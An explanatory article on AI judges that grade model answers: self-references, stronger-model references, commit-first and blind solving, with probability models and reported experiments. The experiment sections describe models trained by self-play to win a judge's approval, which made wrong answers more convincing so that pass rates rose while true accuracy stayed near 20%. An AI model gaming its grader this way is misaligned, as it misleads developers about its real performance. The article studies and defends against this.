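# AI judges that solve the problem before grading, and references written by stronger models

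## How a judge writes and uses its own reference

An AI judge is a language model that grades answers, usually ones written by other language models. Developers use judges to score models on benchmarks and to supply the reward signal for training new ones. Judges are faster and cheaper than human graders, and they can read free text, while a simple program can only check answers in a fixed form, such as a number or a letter.

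A judge that is given only a question and someone's answer has to work out for itself whether the answer is correct, and on a hard question it may fail. If developers don't pay an expert for an answer key, their two main options are to have the judge solve the problem before grading or to give it a solution written by a more capable model.

An illustrative school arithmetic problem in *Do Before You Judge* (Lin, Wei and colleagues, 2025) shows how these methods work. Leo starts with 20 apples and gives half to his sister, which leaves 10. He buys a bag of 12, which makes 22, and uses 5 in a pie, so 17 remain. The candidate answer, which is the one the judge has to grade, is 11. One way to get 11 is to add the new bag before halving: 20 plus 12 is 32, half of that is 16, and 16 less 5 is 11. A grader who checks this arithmetic line by line could easily let it through, because the only mistake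 is the order of events.

### One answer or two

In pointwise grading, the judge receives one candidate answer, such as 11, and returns a verdict or a score. In pairwise grading, it receives two answers, such as 17 and 11, and picks the better one. *S2J* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2025) represents the pairwise case as a question, two answers and a label for the better answer. The judge is right when its pick matches the label.

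Scores from pairwise and pointwise grading can't be compared directly. A judge that guesses on pairs is right half the time. A pairwise judge can also pick 17 for a poor reason, such as that answer coming first, and still get credit for a correct verdict. Lin and colleagues chose pointwise grading partly because pairwise grading is close to a multiple-choice question, and its scores mix position bias with the ability to judge. Pointwise grading also separates accepting a wrong answer from rejecting a right one, two mistakes that can have quite different consequences.

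In either format, the developer can add a reference, which is a solution for the judge to compare with the candidate answer. A gold reference comes from a human expert or an answer key, a self-reference from the judge itself, and a stronger-model reference from a model more capable than the judge. With a reference, the judge only has to check whether 11 and 17 match, instead of working out how many apples Leo has. According to *Judging Against the Reference* (2026), a judge given a reference should grade by it, even if it would have answered the question differently. This rule makes verdicts predictable, but it also carries any mistake in the reference into the verdict.

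### From reading along to solving blind

A language model writes its output in small pieces, and each piece depends on all the text before it, including the prompt. If a judge's prompt contains the candidate's answer of 11, that answer can therefore influence the judge's own working. Anchoring is the pull of a visible candidate answer on the judge's solution or verdict. The term comes from psychology, where it means relying too heavily on a starting value; *How (not) to Incorporate Humans into LLM-evaluation?* traces it to Tversky and Kahneman's 1974 work. The procedures below differ mainly in how much of the work the judge does without seeing the candidate's answer.

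**Step-by-step reasoning about the answer.** In one model call, the judge receives the question and the candidate answer, writes out some reasoning, and then gives a verdict. The judge doesn't have to solve the problem itself. It may follow the candidate's lines (32, then 16, then 11), find each calculation correct, and accept the answer.

A stricter wording tells the judge to solve the problem itself before scoring. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) calls this a recompute prompt. It is the loosest solve-then-judge procedure, because the judge sees the 11 from the start and no rule ties its verdict to its own solution. The judge could write 17 in its working and still accept 11. Sun and colleagues use a more explicit layout for comparing two answers. The judge sees both answers in the prompt and writes a full solution, then an analysis, then its pick, all in one output.

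**Commit-first.** This method also takes one call, and the judge again sees both the question and the candidate answer, but two rules are added. In Zhou's version, the judge must state its own answer in a machine-readable form before it makes any comparison, and the candidate passes only if it matches that answer. Once the judge has committed to 17, an answer of 11 fails, however well it reads. The rules cannot guarantee that the judge commits to 17, though, because it can still see the 11 while solving the problem.

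Papers use the term "commit-first" in different ways. *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors* (Gozel, 2026) uses it to mean that the judge answers from the question alone and then sees the candidate answer. "Blind solving" is the better term for this, since the candidate answer cannot influence a solution the judge wrote without seeing it.

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) introduced to AI judging a method in which the judge writes its own reference answer before grading. The method takes two calls. In the first, the judge receives only the question and writes a solution, for example one that ends in 17. The second prompt contains the question, the judge's solution labeled as a reference answer, and the candidate's answer, which in this example is 11. The judge compares the two and gives its verdict.

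So the candidate can't influence the solution, but it can still influence the verdict, because the judge sees both during the second call and may decide that the reference, not the candidate, is wrong. Lin and colleagues' prompt gives the judge more opportunity to do this, because it has the judge solve the problem again during that call and compare the new answer with both the reference and the candidate. The judge then has to reconcile three answers, including two of its own that may disagree.

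In **blind solving followed by a match**, the judge receives only the question, in one call, and gives its own answer, such as 17. An ordinary program then checks whether the candidate's final answer is the same. No prompt contains the candidate's response, so its tone, length and confident phrasing cannot affect the verdict.

This independence has drawbacks. The program must treat "17", "17 apples" and "seventeen" as equal, or it will reject correct answers over formatting. It checks only the final answer, so a candidate that reaches 17 by two errors that cancel out will pass. Essays and most proofs have no final answer to match, so a model has to make the comparison, and the procedure becomes a pasted self-reference again. Blind solving stops a wrong candidate answer from misleading the judge, but it also prevents a correct one from helping. For example, a judge that would have forgotten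 the pie might notice the omission on reading a correct solution.

### A reference from a stronger model

All of these procedures depend on what the judge can solve. With a stronger-model reference, a stronger model instead writes the solution, seeing only the question. The weaker judge then receives the question, the solution and the candidate answer, as it would with a self-reference. A judge that would have got 22 on its own because it left out the pie can still reject 11 and accept 17 if it follows the reference.

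Having the stronger model write references is cheaper than having it judge every answer. Suppose 20 models take a benchmark of 500 questions, producing 10,000 candidate answers. Judging them all with the stronger model takes 10,000 expensive calls. If it writes references instead, it produces 500 solutions, and a cheap judge compares the 10,000 answers against them. The developer can also reuse the 500 solutions for the next model that takes the test.

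The stronger model's reference may be wrong, because a model that is better on average can still get the problem about Leo's apples wrong. The weaker judge may also use a good reference badly. Comparing 11 with 17 takes almost no skill, but a correct proof can follow a quite different route from the reference, and the judge needs some grasp of the mathematics to recognise that it is correct. On open-ended tasks such as advice or creative writing, the reference is only one of many good responses, so a difference from it may not be a fault.

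The procedures also differ in how much computation each additional answer to the same question requires. A judge that writes its solution before seeing any candidate answer can reuse that solution to grade all of them.

| Procedure | What the solver sees | What settles the verdict | Calls for one answer | Calls for eight answers to one question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning | Question and candidate | The judge's conclusion | 1 | 8 |
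| Commit-first | Question and candidate | Match with the committed answer | 1 | 8 |
| Pasted self-reference | Question only | The judge's comparison | 2 | 9 |
| Blind solving | Question only | Match by a program | 1 | 1 |
| Stronger-model reference | Question only | The judge's comparison | 2, one of them to the stronger model | 9, one of them to the stronger model |

### Counting a judge's mistakes

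Blind solving shows most clearly how a judge's own errors lead to wrong verdicts. Three judges using it on Leo's apples could get three different answers. The first gets 17, so it rejects the candidate's 11 and would accept a correct 17. The second adds the bag before halving, as the candidate did, so it also gets 11 and accepts the wrong answer. The third forgets the pie and gets 22, so it would reject a correct answer of 17. Lin and colleagues describe this last danger as error propagation, in which a judge can penalise a correct response merely because it differs from the judge's own faulty reference.

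The judge that left out the pie would also reject 11, and that verdict would be correct even though the judge's own count of Leo's apples is wrong. When the candidate is wrong, a mistake by the judge, or by whoever wrote its reference, does harm only if it is a shared error, meaning that it leads to the same wrong answer as the candidate's.

Researchers summarise these outcomes over many questions with a few rates, each with its own denominator. Solve accuracy is the share of questions that the judge answers correctly when asked only to solve them. The false-positive rate is the share of *wrong* candidate answers that the judge accepts, and the false-negative rate is the share of *correct* candidate answers that it rejects. Neither error rate means much alone, because a judge that accepts every answer has a false-negative rate of 0% but a false-positive rate of 100%.

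A judge can solve a question and still grade an answer to it wrongly. For example, it may correctly answer 17 when given only the question, yet accept a candidate's answer of 11. Sun and colleagues call this the solve-to-judge gap and define it as the probability of a wrong verdict given that the judge can solve the question. If a judge solves 80 questions out of 100 and gives the wrong verdict on 16 of those 80, its gap is 20%. Its verdicts on the other 20 questions do not affect the gap.

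Many studies also report Cohen's kappa, which measures how much two graders agree beyond what chance would produce. In a hypothetical set of 100 candidate answers, the answer key marks 60 correct and 40 wrong. The judge accepts 54 of the correct answers and 10 of the wrong ones, so its false-negative rate is 10% and its false-positive rate is 25%. It agrees with the key on 54 acceptances and 30 rejections, or 84% of the answers.

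Some of that agreement would arise by luck. The judge accepts 64% of all answers and the key marks 60% correct, so two graders who handed out verdicts at random in those proportions would both say "correct" in 0.64 × 0.60 = 38.4% of cases. They would both say "wrong" in 0.36 × 0.40 = 14.4%. Chance agreement is the sum, 52.8%. Kappa divides the agreement above chance by the most that anyone could achieve above chance:

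κ = (0.84 − 0.528) / (1 − 0.528) = 0.66

Perfect agreement gives 1, and agreement at chance level gives 0.

Kappa depends on the share of answers that are correct, which makes it hard to compare across benchmarks. If the same judge, with the same two error rates, grades 200 answers of which 180 are correct, raw agreement rises to 88.5%, because the judge does better on correct answers and there are now more of them. Kappa falls to 0.50, because two graders who both accept nearly everything would agree most of the time by chance. For this reason *From Sentiment Classification to Actionable and Responsible Feedback* (2026), a literature review that compares models' screening decisions with one person's labels, also reports a second figure, equal to twice the raw agreement minus one. In our example that figure rises from 0.68 to 0.77 while kappa drops. So a judge with a low kappa on a benchmark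 where almost every answer is correct may be no worse than a judge with a higher kappa on another benchmark.

Whether any of these procedures is worth the extra calls depends on how much more accurately a judge grades when it can solve the problem itself, what happens when the judge makes the same mistake as the answer it is grading, and whether a stronger model's solution lets a weaker judge grade as well as a stronger judge.

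## What probability theory predicts about comparing answers with the judge's own

Blind solving followed by a match is the easiest of these procedures to analyse, because the verdict depends only on whether the two answers match. In a first model, let c be the share of candidate answers that are correct, s the judge's solve accuracy, and q the probability that judge and candidate give the same wrong answer on a question they both get wrong. Assume for now that the judge is as likely to solve a question the candidate got right as one the candidate got wrong. Also assume that each question has one correct answer, which the matching program always recognises.

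### Deriving the judge's accuracy

The judge accepts a correct candidate answer only if its own answer is also correct, so the true-positive rate (the share of correct candidate answers that the judge accepts) is s.

When the candidate is wrong, a judge that solves the question will reject it. To accept it, the judge must be wrong too, which has probability 1 − s, and must then land on the same wrong answer, which has probability q. So the false-positive rate is (1 − s)q. Weighting correct and wrong candidates by how common they are gives

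accuracy = c·s + (1 − c)·(1 − (1 − s)q)

Suppose 40% of the candidate answers on a benchmark are correct (c = 0.4) and q = 0.3. All the input values in this example are hypothetical. A judge that solves 80% of the questions accepts 80% of correct answers and 6% of wrong ones, so its verdicts are right 88.4% of the time. A judge that solves only 30% accepts 30% of correct answers and 21% of wrong ones, for an accuracy of 59.4%. Rejecting every answer without reading it would be slightly more accurate, at 60%.

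If q rises to 0.8, the weak judge's accuracy falls to 38.4%. It accepts 56% of wrong answers but still only 30% of correct ones, so its verdicts would be more accurate if reversed.

The weak judge does as well as it does at q = 0.3 because a judge whose own solution is wrong can still correctly reject a wrong answer. *TTRL* (2025) calls this a "Lucky Hit" and documents it in a training method that treats a model's most common answer to each question as the answer key. On AIME 2024, a set of competition mathematics problems, 37% of those keys were correct at first, but 92% of the rewards based on them were correct. The model's wrong answers varied so much that most of them didn't match the incorrect key either.

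High overall accuracy can therefore hide the errors that matter most in training. *TRUER* (2026) examines the same kind of training and finds that most of the remaining reward errors are false positives. Overall accuracy stays high because wrong answers that differ from the key still correctly earn no reward.

### When solving first beats a plain judge

A plain judge reads the candidate answer and gives a verdict without committing to a solution of its own. Suppose it accepts 95% of correct answers and 50% of wrong ones. With c = 0.4, its accuracy is 0.4 × 0.95 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 68%. Setting the accuracy formula equal to 0.68 and solving for s gives the break-even point:

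s = (0.68 − (1 − c)(1 − q)) / (c + (1 − c)q)

This comes to about 0.45 when q = 0.3 and about 0.64 when q = 0.8. Above those solve accuracies, solving first wins.

Real plain judges vary a great deal in how many wrong answers they let through. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, a separate paper from Zhou's on recompute prompts, tested one judge, Qwen2.5-72B, on mathematics. It rejected 68% of the wrong solutions that the small model Llama-3.1-8B had written, but only 17% of those from the much stronger Qwen3-32B. Their explanation is that a strong model's mistakes tend to sit inside consistent, well-structured reasoning, while weak models contradict themselves. Putting these two rates into the model, with everything else unchanged, moves the break-even point a long way:

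| Wrong answers the plain judge accepts | Plain judge's accuracy | Break-even solve accuracy at q = 0.3 | Break-even solve accuracy at q = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32% | 78.8% | 63% | 76% |
| 50% | 68.0% | 45% | 64% |
| 83% | 48.2% | 11% | 41% |

The plain judge in the bottom row is easy to beat because it is so lenient that it does worse than rejecting every answer. The table also holds c at 0.4, although a stronger candidate model would normally get more questions right.

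The share of correct candidate answers, c, has a large effect of its own. If 90% of candidate answers are correct, the judge that accepts 95% of correct answers and 50% of wrong ones is 90.5% accurate. A judge that solves first must solve about 90% of questions correctly to match it, at either value of q, because it rejects a correct answer on nearly every question it fails to solve.

Accuracy is a poor measure of a plain judge in that situation too. *Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 models on checking feedback on students' Python programs. Only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid. Most of the judges accepted over 96% of the valid feedback but rejected less than 25% of the invalid feedback. A judge with exactly those rates would be right about 91% of the time, compared with about 92.5% if it accepted everything.

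Some developers care more about what gets through than about overall accuracy. They may sample answers from a model until the judge accepts one, in which case the important figure is precision, the share of accepted answers that are correct. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, define a judge's "verifier gain" as its precision minus the candidate model's own accuracy. In the simple model,

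precision = c·s / (c·s + (1 − c)(1 − s)q)

At c = 0.4, the plain judge has a precision of 56%, which is 16 points above the 40% of unfiltered answers that are correct. Solving first gives higher precision than this once s passes about 0.36 when q = 0.3, or 0.60 when q = 0.8. These thresholds are slightly lower than the ones for accuracy. The weak judge with s = 0.3 and q = 0.8 has a precision of only 26%, so the answers it accepts are correct less often than unfiltered ones.

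The two kinds of judge are less distinct in practice than all these comparisons imply. Zhou and colleagues found that plain judges often write their own solution for comparison anyway, and that on hard problems, 39.1% of their wrongful rejections contained a mistake in that solution.

### When some questions are harder than others

The judge and the candidate are both more likely to fail on a hard question, but the simple model treats their failures as unrelated. Software engineers met the same problem in systems that run several independently written versions of a program in the hope that they won't all fail together. Eckhardt and Lee set out the mathematics in 1985, in *A theoretical basis for the analysis of redundant software*. Their central idea, as *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of FaultTolerant Software* explains, is that the chance of failure varies between inputs.

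Suppose each of two solvers fails on 10% of easy questions and 50% of hard ones, and half the questions are hard. Each solver then fails 30% of the time overall, and multiplying the overall rates suggests that both fail on 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of questions. But if their failures are independent within each difficulty level, both fail on 1% of easy questions and 25% of hard ones, which averages to 13%. The rate is higher than 9% because the same questions are hard for both solvers, even though neither influences the other.

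To put this into the accuracy formula, we can split the judge's solve accuracy into r, its accuracy on questions the candidate got right, and w, its accuracy on questions the candidate got wrong. The true-positive rate becomes r and the false-positive rate becomes (1 − w)q. A judge with r = 0.95 and w = 0.70 still solves 80% of questions overall when c = 0.4. With q = 0.3, its false-positive rate rises from 6% to 9%, but its grading accuracy also rises, from 88.4% to 92.6%.

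When the judge solves a question incorrectly, its verdict is always wrong if the candidate is right, but wrong only with probability q if the candidate is wrong. Shared difficulty moves the judge's failures from questions the candidate gets right to questions it gets wrong, so for a fixed s and q it can't lower accuracy. But it replaces some false negatives with false positives, which is worse for a developer who mainly wants to keep wrong answers out. And q may not stay fixed, because hard questions sometimes lead everyone to the same wrong answer. If q also rises to 0.8, accuracy falls to 83.6%.

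Shared difficulty also helps explain which models a judge overrates. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) used one model's answers as the key for grading others. The judge overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself and understated that of stronger ones. In the extreme case, a weaker model fails every question that the judge fails, so the judge never rejects a correct answer from that model. Its only grading mistakes are accepting wrong answers that match its own. A stronger model loses credit for questions that it solved and the judge didn't.

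The value of q depends heavily on the answer format. If two solvers pick at random among the wrong options, their answers match a third of the time on a four-option question and a ninth of the time on a ten-option one. Two random wrong numbers would hardly ever match. But models don't err at random. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, sampled the same model repeatedly and measured how often two of its wrong answers to a question matched. Across benchmarks and settings, the rate ranged from 0.10 to 0.59 on open-ended mathematics and from 0.59 to 0.77 on multiple choice. It was higher in every comparison when the model reasoned before answering.

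These figures compare a model with itself, so they are most relevant to a judge that grades its own answers. For pairs of different models, Kim and colleagues report averages that are also well above chance: 0.60 on four-option questions and 0.42 on a set with mostly ten options. A q of 0.3 is therefore plausible for free-form mathematics, and 0.8 is pessimistic for multiple choice.

### Zhou's ceiling on false positives

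Developers often don't know q. In the paper on recompute prompts, Zhou proves a bound that doesn't require it. If a judge solves the problem independently of the candidate and accepts only matching answers, its false-positive rate is at most 1 − w, where w is the judge's solve accuracy on the questions the candidate gets wrong.

The judge accepts a wrong answer, such as 11 for Leo's apples, only if its own answer is the same, so it must have failed the question too. It therefore can't accept a larger share of wrong answers than the share of those questions it fails, which is 1 − w. The simple model satisfies this limit, because (1 − w)q is at most 1 − w.

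Independence lets a developer measure w in a separate test, with no candidate answers in the prompt, and use the result to predict a limit on false positives during grading. Even a judge that has seen the 11 can accept it by matching only if its committed answer is wrong. But without independence, seeing the 11 could cause that error, and the judge would then fail more often while grading than it did when solving alone.

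A false-positive rate above the ceiling shows that the judge is not grading like an independent solver. In Zhou's example, a judge given a recompute prompt accepted 71.9% of wrong answers to school arithmetic problems, although its ceiling was 7%. Zhou concludes that the judge was anchored.

The 7% comes from a solve accuracy of 0.93. That appears to be the judge's accuracy over all the test problems, while the theorem requires its accuracy on the problems the candidate got wrong, which are probably harder. The difference is too small to change the conclusion here, because about 70% of the candidate answers in that test were wrong. Even if all the judge's failures were on those problems, its failure rate there would be 0.07/0.70, or 10%. On a test where only 10% of candidate answers were wrong, the same worst case would put the ceiling at 70%, and using the overall accuracy could change the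 conclusion.

Exceeding the ceiling doesn't by itself prove anchoring, either, because a judge that ignored the candidate and accepted 72% of answers at random would also exceed it. Zhou's comparison of prompts gives more direct evidence. When the same judge had to commit to an answer first, its false-positive rate fell to 1.2%. The test can also miss anchoring. If w = 0.5 and q = 0.3, an independent judge would accept 15% of wrong answers, and anchoring could raise that to 40% without reaching the ceiling of 50%.

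Zhou also converts the excess over the ceiling into a minimum amount of influence. The excess is at most the average shift in the judge's answer probabilities when it sees the candidate. Pinsker's inequality then implies that the shown answer and the judge's answer share at least 2Δ² nats of information, where Δ is the excess and a nat is about 1.44 bits. With Δ = 0.719 − 0.07 = 0.649, the minimum is 0.84 nats, or 1.2 bits, slightly more than the 1 bit in a fair coin toss. With the cautious ceiling of 10%, it falls to 1.1 bits. Both figures assume that the judge adopts the candidate's answer as its own whenever it accepts it, which a recompute prompt doesn't require.

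The bound also limits how far a judge can overstate a model's score. A judge that only rates plausibility might accept every wrong answer, so its reported pass rate can exceed the true accuracy by up to 1 − c, or 60 points when c = 0.4. For an independent solver, the excess is at most (1 − c)(1 − w), or 18 points when c = 0.4 and w = 0.7.

Independence in this sense means only that the judge's solution doesn't depend on the candidate's text, so the two can still make the same mistakes. An extreme case is a model that always gives the same answer to the same question and grades its own work by blind solving. It satisfies Zhou's condition, but its solve accuracy is zero on the questions it got wrong, so the ceiling is 100%, and it accepts all of its errors. Less extreme versions of this problem may be common. Lu and colleagues found that better solvers wrongly accepted more answers from themselves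 or their own model family, and slightly fewer from other families.

### Why adding more judges may not help

A developer with a lenient judge might add more judges and require them to agree. Zhou argues that this can't remove the weakness if every judge responds to plausibility (how convincing an answer looks).

The argument ranks wrong answers on a single scale of plausibility. It requires that every judge be at least as likely to accept a more plausible answer as a less plausible one, and that judges vote independently given an answer's plausibility. The developer can combine the votes by any rule, such as majority or unanimity, that passes an answer when all the judges accept it and never turns an acceptance into a rejection because of an extra vote to accept.

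Unanimity is the strictest such rule. If three judges each accept a fairly plausible wrong answer with probability 0.5, all three accept it 12.5% of the time. If a more plausible wrong answer raises each probability to 0.99, the panel passes it 97% of the time, and any other permitted rule passes it at least as often. As the individual probabilities approach 1, the panel's does too. A panel of a hundred judges would pass the same answer only 37% of the time, but if the judges respond only to plausibility, the panel would reject equally plausible correct answers just as often as wrong ones.

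Judges' average error rates make such a panel look safer than it is. Suppose half of all wrong answers fool each judge 90% of the time and the other half 10%. Each judge then has a false-positive rate of 50%, so three independent judges would all be fooled 12.5% of the time. The true figure is the average of 0.9³ and 0.1³, which is 36.5%. Zhou's three-judge panel unanimously accepted 55% of wrong answers from a model trained to get a judge's approval, compared with the 47% expected if the judges' errors were independent.

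The weakest assumption is probably that all judges share a single scale of plausibility. Judges with different training may find different things convincing, and an answer that convinces one could make another more likely to reject it. The theorem also requires wrong answers plausible enough to fool every judge almost every time, so it is most worrying when training rewards a model for finding them. It doesn't cover judges that run code or solve the problem without seeing the answer, because making an answer more persuasive doesn't change their verdicts.

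Panels seem to add little in practice, even without that pressure. Jain and colleagues found that a majority vote of their 14 judges caught 19.2% of invalid feedback. Letting any four judges veto an item raised this only to 30.9%. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), a panel of nine was worth about 2.2 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of items, which would almost never happen if their errors were independent. *Odds Law* (2026) shows that, in general, the votes of n voters with correlation γ concentrate no better than those of n/(1 + (n − 1)γ) independent voters. At a correlation of 0.1, a thousand voters are worth about ten independent ones.

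Panels of solvers are also limited, but by shared errors rather than plausibility. In *LLMs as a Jury*, Liu (2026) had models from different developers each solve a problem once, without seeing any candidate answer, and took the most common result. Liu assumes that a solver who errs gives one popular wrong answer with probability m and otherwise gives a wrong answer that no other solver gives. Two wrong solvers then agree with probability m², which corresponds to q, and four wrong solvers all agree with probability m⁴, or q². If all four err on 10% of questions, they all give the same wrong answer on 0.9% of questions when q = 0.3 and on 6.4% when q = 0.8.

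Liu's measurements show the same dependence on answer format. The panel never agreed unanimously on a wrong answer in 60 AIME problems, though that is a small sample. It did so on 14.3% of 1,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, a test with up to ten options per question, and no rule based on counting votes could have caught those errors.

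## Experiments that make the judge answer first

In 2023, Zheng and colleagues noticed that GPT-4 misgraded elementary maths questions that it could solve. One question asked for the total price of five books at $20, three at $30 and two at $45. The correct answer is $280. The two candidate answers were $115 and $295, and GPT-4 judged $295 correct. In its explanation, it gave the right subtotals of $100, $90 and $90 but added them up to $295. When it received the question alone, it answered $280.

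A logic question produced the same pattern. Both candidates called a true statement false. GPT-4 approved both, although it called the statement true when it answered the question on its own. Zheng and colleagues concluded that the answers in the prompt had misled the judge, and they saw a similar weakness in GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1. If that is right, a judge should grade better when it works out its own answer before the candidate's answer can influence it.

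### Ten maths questions

To test this, Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4 compare answers from two small models, LLaMA-13B and Vicuna-13B, to ten maths questions. GPT-4 saw each pair in both orders, which made 20 judgments per prompt. A judgment counted as a failure if GPT-4 called a wrong answer correct.

With the default prompt, GPT-4 failed 14 times out of 20. When prompted to solve the question step by step before comparing the answers, it failed 6 times. When given a reference answer it had written in a separate call, it failed 3 times.

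Zheng and colleagues call the second version a chain-of-thought prompt, but it is in effect a recompute prompt. They found that GPT-4's working often contained the same mistake as the answers it was grading, so they moved the solving into a separate call.

The sample is tiny. The fall from 14 failures to 3 is probably real, but the difference between 6 and 3 could easily be chance. An exact test of that difference gives a p-value of about 0.45, even if we treat the 20 judgments as independent, which they aren't because each question appears twice. The experiment therefore supports solving first, but provides little evidence on whether hiding the candidates improves on a recompute prompt. It also counted only wrong answers that GPT-4 accepted, so it would miss any correct answers that GPT-4 rejected because its reference was wrong.

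### Training a model to convince its judge

Zhou ran much larger experiments in 2026. The conditions were also harder, because the candidate model had been trained to win the judge's approval. The main test used models from Alibaba's Qwen3 family and GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic word problems.

In each round of self-play training, a model wrote four answers to each of 128 problems and then graded them itself, without a reference. Zhou paired accepted answers with rejected answers to the same problem, then trained the model with direct preference optimisation, a method that makes the accepted answer in each pair more likely. Most experiments used two rounds and three random seeds.

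Zhou measured the result by comparing final answers on separate test problems with the answer key. The judge had no access to this check, and the key was not used in training, so the model could not learn to exploit it.

For Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, the judge's pass rate on the 1,319 test problems rose from 72% to 94%, while true accuracy stayed at about 20%. In the run that Zhou reports in most detail, the judge ended up accepting about 96% of correct answers and 91% of wrong ones. Its verdicts were therefore right about 27% of the time, while rejecting every answer would have been right about 80% of the time.

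Because the same model wrote and graded the answers, training could have made the judge more lenient. To check this, Zhou took 128 of the test problems and had the original, untrained judge grade the answers written before and after training. The share of wrong answers it accepted still rose from 65% to 89%. The wrong answers it accepted after training were shorter on average and neatly structured, but contained arithmetic errors. When Zhou rewarded matches with the answer key instead of the judge's approval, the gap between the judge's pass rate and accuracy did not widen, and accuracy rose by about three points.

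Zhou deliberately kept the starting accuracy low by having the model answer in a compact format with its extended reasoning turned off, which left many wrong answers for training to make more convincing. When the models could reason before answering, they got 76% to 88% of problems right, and the judge overstated accuracy by only 9 to 13 points after training. On TruthfulQA, a test of factual questions where the model started at 89%, the judge slightly understated its accuracy. The 74-point gap in the main experiment therefore comes from a candidate that is usually wrong. The danger for developers is greatest on problems near the limit of what the candidate can do.

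### Which defences worked

A larger judge or one from another developer helped only a little. After the smaller model was trained, Qwen3-14B still accepted 77% of its wrong answers, Google's Gemma-3-12B accepted 92%, and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B accepted 57%. All three had accepted fewer before, even though the training used only the smaller model's own verdicts.

Rewarding the model only when all three judges on a panel approved did not help either. By the end of training, the panel accepted 73% of wrong answers, up from 41%. Qwen3-14B, which had no part in that reward, accepted 85%, up from 56%.

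Changing the procedure made far more difference than changing the judge:

| Procedure, with Qwen3-4B as judge | Wrong answers accepted after training | Test problems |
|---|---|---|
| Plain grading | 89% | 128 |
| Recompute prompt | 71.9% | 128 |
| Commit-first | 1.2% | 128 |
| Plain grading | 91% | 1,319 |
| Blind solving | 1.0% | 1,319 |

The recompute prompt asked for a fresh solution and also told the judge to reject the answer when unsure. The smaller test had about 90 wrong answers, so the 1.2% for commit-first means the judge accepted roughly one of them, and the true rate could be several times higher. The difference from 71.9% is still far too large to be chance.

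Zhou attributes the difference to anchoring, which may be part of the explanation, but the recompute prompt may also have had little chance to work. The plain judge already had instructions to solve the problem independently and to return only two scores and an explanation, within 256 tokens, or fewer than 200 words. If the judge filled in the fields in the order listed, it gave its score before writing any working. The recompute prompt made the instruction to solve the problem firmer but apparently didn't add room for the working.

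Commit-first changed at least two things. It made the judge produce an answer, and it replaced the judge's own verdict with a matching rule. An experiment that added only the matching rule, or only more room to work through the problem, would show how much each contributes.

Seeing wrong answers did the judge no obvious harm, which counts against the simplest version of the anchoring explanation. When it had to commit to an answer before grading, it was correct on 97% of problems, even though most of the candidate answers it saw were wrong. When it worked alone, it was correct on 93%. So the plain judge may have failed mainly because it seldom solved the problems at all. By contrast, GPT-4 in 2023 did try to solve the questions, but copied the candidates' mistakes while doing so.

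With blind solving, Qwen3-4B accepted 97% of correct answers on the full test set and about 1% of wrong ones, both before and after the last round of training. Under the independence bound, it could have accepted up to about 8% of wrong answers on this set. The actual rate was much lower because, when both models failed, they gave the same wrong answer only about one time in seven or eight, even though they are closely related.

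### Other models, and blind solving as a reward

Commit-first also worked with a judge from another model family. When Llama-3.1-8B graded answers directly, it barely distinguished right from wrong ones, and its acceptance rates for the two were only 8 percentage points apart. With commit-first, the difference was 91 points, and the judge accepted 3.5% of wrong answers.

The inflation was less consistent across models. When Llama-3.1-8B was both candidate and judge, the gap between its pass rate and its accuracy also grew, but by less. At the start, it accepted only 13% of its own wrong answers, so training had few accepted mistakes to reinforce.

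Zhou also repeated the full experiment with Gemma-3-12B in both roles, using five random seeds. In three runs, the judge's pass rate rose by 16 to 21 points with no significant change in accuracy. In the other two, the pass rate did not rise. So training against a plain judge is likely, but not certain, to cause this kind of failure.

A blind solver can also supply the reward during training. In Zhou's test with Qwen3-4B, an answer earned a reward only if it matched the judge's own. Across three runs, the judge accepted none of the roughly 380 wrong answers Zhou checked, so its true false-positive rate is probably below 1%. For the Gemma model, Zhou used Qwen3-4B as the blind solver. In all three runs, the false-positive rate stayed near 0.5%, and the pass rate stayed almost equal to true accuracy.

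The three successful Gemma runs are slightly weaker evidence than they appear. One of the three seeds had shown no inflation under the plain judge either, so blind solving had inflation to prevent in only two runs. The solver also had extended reasoning turned on and could write 2,048 tokens, against 256 for the plain judge. When Zhou tested Qwen3-4B on the misleading Gemma answers from those two runs, Qwen3-4B accepted over 60% as a plain judge and at most 1% as a blind solver. Some of that improvement presumably comes from the extra reasoning.

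Blind solving left the trained model's maths accuracy roughly flat, and even the true answer key had raised it by only about three points. The experiments show that the reward resists inflation, but the training runs were short and used only a few hundred problems, so they can't show how much a model would learn from it over a long run.

### When the judge cannot solve the task

Commit-first works so well on school arithmetic partly because Qwen3-4B is good at it. Zhou also tested the method on computer programs, where the judge is less capable.

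Qwen3-1.7B wrote 16 programs for each of 120 programming problems from LiveCodeBench. A judge graded the programs, and for each problem Zhou ran one that the judge approved against hidden tests. This puts pressure on the judge similar to that of training, because a larger pool is more likely to contain a wrong program that looks right. Zhou measured how far the judge overstated quality by taking the share of selected programs it accepted and subtracting the share that passed the tests.

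When Qwen3-1.7B judged its own programs, increasing the number of programs per problem from one to sixteen mostly gave it more opportunities to be wrong. The overstatement rose from 0.20 to 0.588, while the share of selected programs that passed the tests rose only from 27% to 29%.

For commit-first, the judge had to sketch its own algorithm before scoring. Zhou also tried a version in which it had to write a complete, runnable program:

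| Judge | Plain grading | Commit-first with a sketch | Commit-first with a runnable program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.588 | 0.637 | 0.664 |
| Qwen3-4B | not reported | 0.308 | not reported |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.378 | 0.227 | 0.231 |
| Qwen3-14B | not reported | 0.225 | 0.197 |

The smallest judge did worse when it answered first. Most of its own solutions were wrong, so it was usually comparing the programs with a bad reference. This fits the independence bound, which limits false positives only as far as the judge can solve the problems. But the increase from 0.588 to 0.637 is not much larger than the variation Zhou saw between repeated batches of programs, so it is safer to conclude only that commit-first didn't help this judge.

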